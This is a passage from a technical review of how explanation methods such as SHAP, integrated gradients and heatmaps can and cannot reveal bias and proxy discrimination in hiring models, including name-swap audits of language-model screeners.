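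Leininger and colleagues stress that recoverable information does not prove discrimination. A screening model would learn to penalise "Fachkraft" only if the word helped it predict outcomes in its training data, as "executed" did in Amazon's past hiring data.

### When relevance on "netball" is evidence

One of the five sets of lines that Tan and colleagues wrote for Chinese women includes "Netball Team", yoga, Pilates and café-hopping for Instagram. They showed that people and models recognised the sets as a whole, but not that "netball" signals sex by itself, so an auditor who finds the word with a large negative score still has to check whether it does.

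The check is a count. Suppose a pool has 500 women and 500 men, and "netball" appears on 40 of the women's résumés and 2 of the men's. "Rowing" appears on 25 of each. Deleting either word raises an applicant's score by 5 points, so both have an occlusion score of −5. If a word has the same effect on everyone who uses it, its contribution to the difference between women's and men's average scores is

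effect of the word × [P(word | woman) − P(word | man)].

| Word | Women who use it | Men who use it | Relevance | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Netball" | 8% | 0.4% | −5 | −0.38 |
| "Rowing" | 5% | 5% | −5 | 0 |

The two words look equally suspicious on a relevance chart, but only "netball" puts women at a disadvantage as a group. Each woman who mentions netball loses 5 points, but the average gap is only 0.38 points because few women mention it. Comparing how often men and women use a word would also reveal the signal in neutral-looking words such as "Fachkraft", which a reader would probably skip over on a chart.

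Even then, the auditor knows only that the penalty falls mainly on women, and the model may be marking down every sport. In this example it marks down rowing just as much, which suggests that it penalizes sports in general. The auditor could learn more by replacing "netball" with similar activities that are more common among men.

### What an explanation leaves out

An explanation can assign relevance only to the features it covers. Hansen and Loftus (2023) illustrate this in *Model-Agnostic Auditing* with a simulation of 2,000 jobseekers. Sex and age affected experience, and experience affected the chance of an interview. One of their models had experience as its only input. They examined it with a partial dependence plot, which sets one feature to each possible value in turn and shows the average prediction. The plot could show only how the prediction varied with experience, even though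 sex had influenced every applicant's experience.

Experience is a mediator here because part of the effect of sex on interviews passes through it. An auditor would want to know how much experience differs between men and women, whether or not an employer may lawfully rely on it. The plot can also hide a bias when the model receives sex as an input. In the simulated data, getting older improved the chances of one sex and reduced those of the other, so an average over both could be nearly flat.

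Hansen and Loftus doubt that any method using only a model's inputs and outputs is enough for a high-stakes audit. They tested only partial dependence plots and left SHAP and LIME to later work. Those two methods also can't assign relevance to sex when it is not an input, and neither can gradients or LRP, even though they use the model's internals.

A protected attribute can also get little relevance when it is among the inputs. *FairLint-DL* (2026), which presents a tool for finding bias in neural networks, tested a network trained on US census data to predict income. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, but the impact ratio between racial groups was 0.564, far below the four-fifths threshold. The paper attributes the gap to proxies, which is plausible because the network hardly used race directly. An auditor who looked only at the score for race would have missed the gap.

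### Three models with the same predictions

When a model receives both an attribute and a close proxy, their relevance scores depend on how the model combines them. Suppose every man in a pool attended a technical school and every woman attended a general one. Let x₁ be 1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and let x₂ be 1 for a technical school and −1 for a general one. Then x₁ always equals x₂, and each applicant gets the same score from all three models below. A man's score is 2, and the average score over a pool with equal numbers of men and women is 0.

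| Model | Relevance of sex | Relevance of school | Change if only the sex field is switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| 2x₂ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 | −2 |

These scores describe the models correctly, and the last column shows that the models rely on sex to different degrees. But the models' outputs differ only for people who are not in the pool, such as a man from a general school. The training data give no reason to prefer one model over another, so chance may determine which one a developer gets. A developer who wants a low score for sex could choose 2x₂ without changing any decision about the people in the pool.

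The total relevance of sex and school is 2 in all three cases. An auditor who does not need to separate an attribute from its proxies can report that total, which does not depend on how the model splits its reliance among them.

### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

Shapley values require the model's average output when only some features are known. Marginal Shapley values fill in each unknown feature with values from the whole pool, regardless of the known ones. Conditional Shapley values use only applicants who match the known features:

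marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The scores in the table above are marginal. The conditional scores for a man under the model 2x₂ are calculated from the average output when nothing is known about him, which is 0. Learning his sex also reveals his school, so the average rises to 2. Learning his school first has the same effect. The feature learned first therefore gets the full 2, and averaging over both orders gives 1 for sex and 1 for school. The other two models also get (1, 1), because conditional scores depend only on a model's outputs for real applicants, which are the same for all three models.

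Proxies are rarely perfect. Suppose instead that 90% of the men and 10% of the women attended a technical school, and the model is 2x₂, with no sex field at all. The average output for men is now 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.6, and for women it is −1.6. Two applicants from technical schools get these scores:

| Applicant | Output | Marginal: sex, school | Conditional: sex, school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 2 | 0, 2 | 0.8, 1.2 |
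| Woman | 2 | 0, 2 | −0.8, 2.8 |

The marginal values correctly show that the model ignores sex when the school is fixed. But they also make the model look harmless, although men score 3.2 points more than women on average. The conditional values show that sex and the output are connected. But they explain the output differently for two people to whom the model gives the same score, and readers could easily misread the woman's −0.8 as a penalty for being a woman.

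*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) makes the same point with a model that uses only one of two related features. The unused feature's marginal value is always zero, but its conditional value may not be. Popoola and Sheppard warn that the way SHAP divides credit between a protected attribute and its proxies can be technically correct but misleading about the source of discrimination.

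Researchers disagree about which version to use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and they found that different versions worked better for credit risk and for biological discovery. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), conditional values can reveal hidden dependencies, while marginal values show which of two correlated features a model uses and are much simpler to estimate. Marginal values, however, require running the model on unrealistic combinations of features. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) notes that this forces the model to extrapolate to regions where it had little or no training data.

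Marginal values are better for testing reliance, as defined at the start, because they give zero to a feature the model does not use. Conditional values depend on the applicants as well as the model. If the auditor knows each applicant's sex, comparing the average outputs for men and women (1.6 and −1.6 here) is a simpler way to show the same connection between sex and the model's output.

### The Attribution Impossibility

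Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that correlated features limit what any ranking of features can achieve. They consider global scores, such as the mean absolute SHAP value of each feature, and three properties that one might want from a ranking:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives one feature a higher score than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
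- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete:** for any two features, the ranking puts one above the other, with no ties.

The theorem requires one condition, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. For any two features in a correlated group, the training procedure must be able to produce one model that scores the first feature higher and another that scores the second higher. The models 2x₁ and 2x₂ meet this condition.

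A complete ranking has to put either sex or school on top. If it puts sex on top, a stable ranking must do so for every model, including 2x₂. But 2x₂ gives school the higher score, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. Putting school on top causes the same problem with 2x₁. No ranking can therefore be complete, stable and faithful at once. The researchers confirmed the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments.

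Because training involves chance, a model often relies on one of several correlated features more than the others. Gradient boosting, for example, builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. If two features carry similar information and the first tree uses one of them, later trees gain less from using the other. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, the feature chosen first was used 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the others in its group, depending on the depth of the trees. Lasso, a kind of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, tends to keep one feature and drop the rest. Random forests train their trees independently, so the scores of equivalent features even out as the number of trees grows.

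Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The theorem still applies to conditional Shapley values if the two features have equal effects on the outcome and play the same causal role.

### When a proxy audit is a coin flip

Suppose an auditor trains one model and flags a proxy if it scores higher than a correlated, unprotected feature. Caraker and colleagues show that if the two features are about equally important, the proxy has about a one-half chance of being flagged. A second auditor who retrains the model with a different random seed will then reach the opposite conclusion about half the time.

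The result depends on how the typical difference in importance, Δ, compares with σ, the amount by which that difference varies between retrained models. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the chance of putting two features in the wrong order after averaging M models is Φ(−Δ√M / σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives:

| Δ/σ | 1 model | 5 models | 25 models |
|---|---|---|---|
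| 0 (equal importance) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.15 | 44% | 37% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 16% | 1% | almost 0% |

The coin flip is therefore the extreme case, and correlation alone does not produce it. When two simulated features had a correlation of 0.5 and equal effects, their order flipped 50% of the time, but it never flipped when their effects were 1.1 and 0.9. The difference needed to prevent flips at higher correlations is unclear. With effects of 1.1 and 0.9 and a correlation of 0.9, the paper reports flips 48% of the time in one experiment and none in another.

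The corollary also covers a narrower kind of audit than the paper's summary suggests, because it concerns only the order of two features, which an auditor may not need. If a proxy scores 0.9 and the other feature 1.1 in one model, and the scores are reversed in another, their ranks switch but both models clearly use the proxy. Caraker and colleagues also say that the conclusion of an unstable audit depends on the random seed and not on the model's actual reliance, but the models 2x₁ and 2x₂ do rely on different features, and an explanation that shows this is right about both. The auditor still can't assume that a finding about the current model will hold for the next one, which matters for hiring tools because a vendor may retrain its model between audits.

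### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH. The auditor trains the model many times with different random seeds, computes the mean absolute SHAP values for each version, and averages them. If two features are interchangeable, their averages approach the same value, and the auditor reports a tie. In a test on synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced how often correlated features switched order, from 18.7% to 3.7%.

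To keep the chance of a wrong order below 5%, the auditor needs about 2.71 × σ²/Δ² models, which is 11 if Δ/σ is 0.5 and about 120 if it is 0.15. The researchers suggest starting with 5 models and adding more only for pairs that remain unclear, which they estimate would take about 12 models on average. Training that many small models on a spreadsheet takes little computing, but an outside auditor who lacks the training data cannot do it, and neither can an employer that rents a large language model.

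The other drawback is that the average no longer describes the model in use. Averaging the three models in the school example gives sex and school a score of 1 each, the same scores that conditional Shapley values gave for each model. An auditor using either method couldn't tell that the employer had deployed 2x₁, which uses sex directly. When someone needs to know about a particular model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting its scores alongside the average, with a warning about instability. The auditor can also switch the sex field and rerun the deployed model without retraining it.

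### Whether people notice a proxy

In the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues, described at the start, charts of each feature's contribution helped people notice bias through gender but not through universities. Each of the 350 participants judged 20 applicants with the help of a model that predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. The table compares participants who saw the charts with those who did not, before anyone had told either group about the bias.

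| Effect of the charts | Profiles with gender | Profiles with university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness, from 1 to 5 | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Share who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model | +33 points | −3 points (not significant) |
| Share of women whom participants expected to repay on time | −13 points | −7 points |
| Women's rate divided by men's rate | −0.13 | −0.10 |

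Some participants who saw the charts seem to have treated the bias as information about the applicant. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

After ten applicants, the researchers told participants that the model favoured men. Some of those who saw universities also received a chart showing how strongly each university was associated with women or men. Among people who had both this information and the explanations, the fairness rating fell by 0.66, the share of women they expected to repay rose by 10 points, and women's rate relative to men's rose by 0.16. The survey halfway through asked everyone whether the model was fair, which may have caused some of this change.

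The improvement also started from a low point, because the explanations had made decisions less fair. People who received everything had a ratio only 0.03 higher than people who received neither explanations nor disclosures, and the difference was not statistically significant. They were better at recognising the bias but not clearly better at correcting it. An audit report could at least print, next to each high-scoring word, how often it appears on men's and women's applications, so that readers don't have to guess.

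## Whether relevance scores describe the model correctly

A relevance score is faithful if it matches what drives the model's output. As the last section showed, scores can change when a developer retrains a model and still be faithful to each version, so faithfulness is different from stability. Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody knows in advance which features a large model uses, so researchers either look for indirect evidence or build models whose behaviour they already know.

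### Deleting the most relevant words

The most common indirect test, which Wang and colleagues also used, removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and reruns the model. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, use two standard measures for text:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top words)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the top words alone)

Suppose a model gives an applicant an 80% probability of an interview. Deleting the five words with the highest relevance scores cuts this to 50%, so comprehensiveness is 30 points. Keeping only those five words gives 75%, so sufficiency is 5 points. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency close to zero.

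A model's output may be erratic on such unusual text, so Dhaini and colleagues also use "soft" versions of both measures. These leave every token in place and partly mask the numbers that represent it, in proportion to its relevance.

Papanikou and colleagues ran a deletion test on their model of US census incomes. For 500 people, they replaced features with their average values, starting with the feature that each explanation method ranked highest. The predicted probability fell faster with LIME's and SHAP's rankings than with a random order. They take this as evidence that the rankings can be trusted, but a random order is easy to beat. A ranking can also pass the test when one of its scores is badly wrong, as long as most of the features near the top matter. An auditor who wants to know whether the score for "women's" is right needs a stricter test.

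### Early checks and conflicting explanations

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two checks for heatmaps. One replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, and the other trains a network on images with shuffled labels. A heatmap that looks the same afterwards can't describe what the original network learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM.

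*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the randomisation check confuses the model's effect on the heatmap with other influences. On tasks designed to separate them, guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient, so a method's result depends partly on the task. Passing the check is also only a minimum requirement, because a heatmap may change when the weights change and still highlight the wrong things.

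Another warning sign was that popular methods often give widely different results, according to earlier findings cited in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025). Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong, because they may measure different things, as they did for the small résumé scorer. But it does let a vendor pick the method that makes a tool look best. Agreement doesn't prove that the scores are faithful to the model either, since integrated gradients and SHAP will both give a black pixel zero relevance if they share a black baseline.

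### Models trained to use a planted signal

A stronger test starts with a model that relies on a signal the researchers added to its training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They added a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class only. For example, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

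The researchers then checked whether the networks had learned to rely on the signal. They took images that a network had assigned to some other class, added the signal, and counted how many switched to the class that had carried it in training. If more than 85% switched, they treated the network as relying on the signal. In normal networks, used for comparison, fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class. This check is the image equivalent of a substitution test, and the researchers used its result as the ground truth for judging the explanations.

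A perfect heatmap for a network that relies on the tag would highlight the tag and nothing else. The researchers measured how closely real heatmaps resembled this ideal, using an index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. They regarded 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. All the images behind these figures contained the tag:

| Task | Method | Network that relied on the tag | Network that ignored it |
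|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Bone age | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Bone age | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Dog breeds | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dog breeds | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Dog breeds | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag both when the network relied on it and when the network ignored it. In the dog task, gradient heatmaps resembled the ideal slightly more for the network that ignored the tag than for the one that relied on it. So if a heatmap highlights a photo studio's logo on an applicant's portrait, the auditor still has to remove the logo and score the portrait again to check whether the model relied on it.

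Background blur was harder to detect. None of the methods reliably showed that a network relied on it, even though the researchers knew what to look for. Many phones blur the background of a portrait automatically, so a hiring model could learn to favour applicants who own such a phone. An auditor could not tell from relevance on the background that the model was responding to the blur.

### Signals the auditor does not know about

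Adebayo and colleagues were most interested in signals that nobody suspects. They imagined an engineer who looks only at images without the tag, and compared the heatmaps the two kinds of network produced for those images. For the tag, the similarity was 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that the heatmaps would not alert the engineer. But on their own scale, the lower figures mean the heatmaps looked quite different. Still, an engineer with only one network has nothing to compare it with, and the difference may not point to a tag.

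An auditor who examines an employer's real applications is more likely to find the signal, because some of them will probably contain it. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tag on horse pictures this way. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing heatmaps on images that contain the suspected signal and for the class the signal favours. In hiring, this means computing heatmaps for the "invite" score on portraits with the logo.

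The researchers also tested TCAV, the concept test described in the section on images. It detected the tag and the stripes when given them as concepts. It missed the blur but gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps.

In a separate experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, judged whether to deploy a dog-breed classifier. They rated each model from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some knew about the possible planted signals and others did not. These are the median ratings of models that relied on a signal:

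| What participants saw | Not told about signals | Told about signals |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of an image. Its heatmaps made people less enthusiastic about the flawed models, but only people who had TCAV scores and knew about the signals rejected them. The training images seem to have made people wary of models in general, since people who saw them gave sound models a median rating of 3 too.

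### A classifier that reads the heatmaps

People may overlook information that the heatmaps contain. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by replacing the human reader with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy in telling the two kinds apart, so 0.5 means the explanations contain no usable information about the signal.

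The images were simple computer-drawn shapes from two public datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes. The signals were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole picture. With integrated gradients, the results were:

| Signal | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
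| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

"Unrelated" images neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class that had carried it in training. People could see nothing unusual in the 3dshapes heatmaps for these images, but the classifier could sort the heatmaps almost perfectly, so they contained evidence of a hidden shortcut that a human reader would miss.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the similarity index. They created ideal heatmaps, which highlighted exactly the right area, and others that were pure noise. In the test for a known signal, the ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. The classifier's accuracy was 0.82 on the ideal heatmaps and 0.51 on the noise. The heatmaps showed simple shapes, so the index may work better on X-rays. Even so, the size of the false alarms in the earlier table is less certain than it looks.

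The reply does not give auditors a practical way to find unknown signals. The researchers trained the classifier on 140 networks that they had labelled as relying on a particular signal or not. To build such a training set, an auditor would have to guess the signal first and be able to retrain the vendor's model many times. It is still unclear whether a classifier trained on some signals could recognise others, or would work on real portraits.

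### Synthetic CVs with known effects

Planted tags are very different from the information on a job application. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that includes CVs and checks explanations of concepts such as education or race. These explanations give one number for the whole concept, however many words express it, and the researchers did not test scores for individual words.

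They wrote a set of formulas that link an applicant's sex, race and age to education, and education to work experience, certificates, volunteering and the quality of the application. They drew values from these formulas and had GPT-4o write a personal statement of about 300 words that mentioned every value. They then changed one concept, recalculated everything that depended on it, and had GPT-4o write the statement again with the same outline and the same invented personal details. The difference between a screening model's outputs on the two statements is the true effect of the change on that model.

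Order-faithfulness measures whether an explanation correctly ranks two changes by their effect on the model's output. Suppose a different education raises an applicant's probability of a "recommended" verdict by 20 points, and a different race raises it by 5. An explanation that estimates 10 and 6 points gets the order right, although both numbers are wrong, while one that estimates 3 and 6 gets the order wrong. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing would score about 0.5.

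The best method found another statement that had the changed concept but was otherwise similar, and compared the model's outputs on the two. It judged similarity with a language model the researchers had trained on the same screening task. Its order-faithfulness was 0.72 on CVs and 0.74 across the benchmark's three datasets, which also cover disease and workplace violence. A method that had a language model rewrite the statement scored only 0.52 on CVs.

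Toker and colleagues also ranked the concepts by their overall effect on each model. For GPT-4o as a screener of CVs, they compared the true ranking with those of two explanation methods:

| Ranking | Largest effect | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | Work experience | Education | Race |
| Matching similar statements | Education | Work experience | Age |
| Rewriting the statement | Education | Work experience | Socioeconomic status |

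Neither method ranked race in its top three features. An auditor who relied on either list would have missed that a protected attribute was among the strongest influences on the model's decisions.

That does not prove that GPT-4o relied on race in the sense used here, because changing an applicant's race in this benchmark also changes the rest of the CV. Take a Black woman aged 24 to 32, and set the random terms in the formulas to their averages. She has a high-school education and two to five years of experience. If her race becomes Asian, the formulas give her a master's degree and six to ten years of experience. A model that ignored race completely would still prefer the new statement. The true effect of race in the table is therefore a total effect, including what passes through education and experience. (Toker and colleagues chose the formulas for the test and do not present them as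 a description of real applicants.)

This also makes the poor result for rewriting less worrying for substitution tests. The prompt let the rewriting model adjust details such as education, but the model had to estimate how much they should change, with no way to be sure. An auditor who changes only the name avoids this problem, because the test is then whether the audited model relies on the name.

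### What the scores cannot guarantee

Some failures would remain even if the scores were calculated perfectly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, that are both complete (the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linear. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect.

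An example with a career gap shows the problem. Such gaps may be a proxy for sex if women take more of them. Three invented scorers give these results for an applicant whose other details stay fixed:

| Scorer | No gap | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | Relevance of a 12-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| B | 70 | 76 | 70 | 64 | 0 |
| C | 70 | 64 | 70 | 76 | 0 |

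The baseline is an applicant with no gap. Only one feature differs from the baseline, so by completeness its relevance score must be 70 − 70 = 0 for all three scorers. But scorer A ignores gaps, scorer B takes off a point for every month beyond the sixth, and scorer C adds a point for each of those months. An auditor who saw only the zero could not tell which scorer the employer used. The gradient at 12 months does distinguish them, because it is 0 for A, −1 point per month for B and +1 point per month for C.

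The theorem extends this to any two patterns of behaviour near an applicant. For example, an auditor may want a rule that uses the relevance score to decide whether a model reacts to small changes in the gap. Sensitivity is the rule's chance of flagging a model that does react, and specificity is its chance of clearing one that doesn't. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that could have produced the scores. The theorem says that

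specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A rule guaranteed to catch 90% of the models that react can therefore be guaranteed to clear at most 10% of those that don't. The auditor could do as well by ignoring the scores and flagging 90% of models at random.

The result holds under these conditions:

- The feature can take many values, like the length of a gap or the brightness of a pixel.
- The baseline includes values outside the range that the auditor is asking about.
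- The developer could have used any of a wide range of models. Neural networks of moderate size qualify, but plain weighted sums do not.
- The auditor has no further information about the model or how the developer trained it.

A word that is either present or absent does not meet the first condition, but similar failures can occur. Suppose a word adds 3 points to a résumé that shows experience and subtracts 3 points from one that doesn't. For an experienced applicant, the word's Shapley value relative to a blank résumé is the average of +3 and −3, which is zero, even though deleting the word would lower the applicant's score by 3 points.

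To test whether a worst-case theorem matters in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used relevance scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to small changes in the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. However, the image tests examined single pixels, while an auditor would normally look at a whole region, such as the hair.

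These findings are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, whose relevance scores helped identify biased predictions of toxic comments. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible model, but scores may work well on a particular one. An auditor has to check whether they do by changing the input and running the model.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same approach. They show that if a model's output can't change faster than a known rate L, then testing n random values within a distance δ of the original will detect a change of size ε with probability

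1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

If L is 1, the distance is 0.05 and the change is 0.01, five runs will detect the change 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows quickly when several features can change together. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. Testing a name swap takes far fewer runs, because the auditor only has to try the names that matter.

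### Simpler models and groups of features

Explanations become more informative when the auditor knows that the model is simple. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other inputs, beyond what can be inferred from the prediction alone. Suppose a vendor discloses that its tool is a decision tree and provides one applicant's score with exact SHAP values. If the tree can have any depth, the SHAP values are not informative, because some tree would match them and still produce any decisions about other applicants that were possible given the score alone. If the vendor also guarantees that the tree has only a few levels, the SHAP values do rule out some of those decisions.

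Gradients also become informative if the auditor knows that neither the output nor its slope can change too sharply, so the auditor should ask the vendor for such limits along with the explanations. Günther and colleagues proved their results for tabular data, and large language models are far from simple in this sense.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that scoring each feature separately can fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. For a résumé, that could mean one score for all the lines that together suggest the applicant's sex.

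Finally, Popoola and Sheppard warn that a dishonest developer can build a model whose explanations hide the features it uses.

### Explanations that are worse for one group

An explanation method can be accurate on average and still describe the model less well for women than for men. Dhaini and colleagues tested six methods for such differences, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four versions of BERT and on GPT-2, an early language model. One of their datasets has 1,610 pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words, such as "She is cynically false about her childhood" and the same sentence about a man. The models had to identify the gender, so the gendered words must have affected their answers.

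Dhaini and colleagues measured faithfulness with comprehensiveness, sufficiency and their soft versions. They also measured how many words the relevance was spread across and how much an explanation changed when the input changed slightly. All six explanation methods could produce significant differences between male and female sentences on all of these measures. The differences remained when they trained models only on a gender-balanced dataset. The researchers therefore attribute these differences mainly to the explanation methods and not to bias in the models.

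With more than a thousand pairs, even a small difference can be statistically significant. Identifying gender is also very different from screening applicants. But if explanations of women's scores are less faithful, an auditor is more likely to overlook an unfair penalty on a woman's résumé than on a man's.

An auditor can check whether the explanations are less accurate for one group by running the deletion test separately for each group. Suppose that deleting the five words rated most relevant lowers men's scores by 20 points on average and women's by only 8. The explanations may be wrong about which words matter most in women's résumés. Or the model's scores for women may depend on more words, so that any five have a small effect. Deleting ten or twenty words, and comparing the result with deleting the same number at random, would help show which is true.

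## Language models that screen applicants and state their reasons

Amazon trained its screener on ten years of the company's own résumés. An employer can use a general-purpose language model without such data, by giving it a job description and a résumé and asking whether to interview the applicant. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes a screener of this kind that Gaebler, Goel and colleagues built for teaching jobs in Texas. Each prompt contained the job requirements, the applicant's résumé and a transcript of their recorded interview answers. The model summarised the applicant's qualifications, rated their experience, professionalism and fit, and recommended on a scale from 1 to 5 whether to hire them.

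Relevance scores are harder to obtain and interpret when a language model screens applicants. The prompt is long, and parts of it describe the job or the company rather than the applicant. Employers often use the model through an online service that returns only text, so auditors can't compute gradients or use LRP. The model may also write a summary or a chain of reasoning before it decides, so its final "yes" or "no" depends on its own text as well as the applicant's.

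### Three kinds of explanation

Besides using relevance scores, an auditor can read the reasons the model writes or examine its activations, which are the numbers it computes for each token at each layer.

| Explanation | What it gives | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance scores | Each word's share of the output | Outputs for occlusion; internals for most other methods |
| Written reasons | The model's own account of its decision, in prose | Outputs |
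| Activation readings | How strongly the model represents a concept, such as the applicant's sex | Internals |

Suppose a model rejects an applicant named Emily. Her name gets a negative relevance score, the model's written reason is a lack of cloud experience, and an activation reading shows that the model represents her as a woman. These findings are compatible, but none of them shows that the model would have accepted the same application under the name Ryan. An auditor can check this with a substitution test, which changes the name and runs the model again.

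### Relevance that falls on the model's own words

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend on all the earlier ones. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that many explanations count only the prompt's direct influence on each new token and ignore its indirect influence through the text generated in between. Their method, CAGE, uses an ordinary relevance method to score every earlier token's direct influence on each new one. It then sets negative scores to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and traces the influence back to the prompt.

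For example, suppose a model reads a name and a work history, writes one sentence of reasoning and then decides:

| | Name | Work history | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on the reasoning | 0.40 | 0.60 | – |
| Direct influence on the decision | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Total influence on the decision | 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.37 | 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.63 | – |

The name has a direct influence of 5% but a total influence of 37%. For longer reasoning, A(I − A)⁻¹ adds up the influence along every path, where A is the matrix of direct influences and I is the identity matrix.

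In a test of Qwen3-4B outside hiring, *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) found that the model's generated text had a larger share of the relevance than the original prompt by about the 30th token. High relevance scores may also be uninformative. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), whose result also comes from outside hiring, reports that the most frequent high-scoring tokens in reasoning were mostly spaces, punctuation and words from the question.

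Like Grad-CAM, CAGE discards negative scores, so it can miss a name that counted against the applicant. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps both positive and negative scores. Its method measures how much less probable the whole response, including the reasoning, becomes when the prompt's words are masked, and divides the difference among those words. It needs access to the model's internals. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) proposes AttriCoT, which scores the steps of a reasoning trace and needs only output probabilities. The number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of steps.

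All these methods explain a response that the model has already written. If a name led the model to write "not competitive enough", the answer "no" will probably follow whatever the name is. An auditor who swaps the name should therefore let the model write its reasoning again from the start.

### Name swaps across fourteen models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same substitution test on fourteen language models. They created four pairs of fictitious applicants for each of 6,006 entry-level US job postings, or 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or White. Each model answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. A second comparison used 48,048 pairs of men and women. The table shows the differences in percentage points, with "n.s." where the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

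| Model | Released | White rate minus Black rate | Men's rate minus women's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | −0.37 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
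| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
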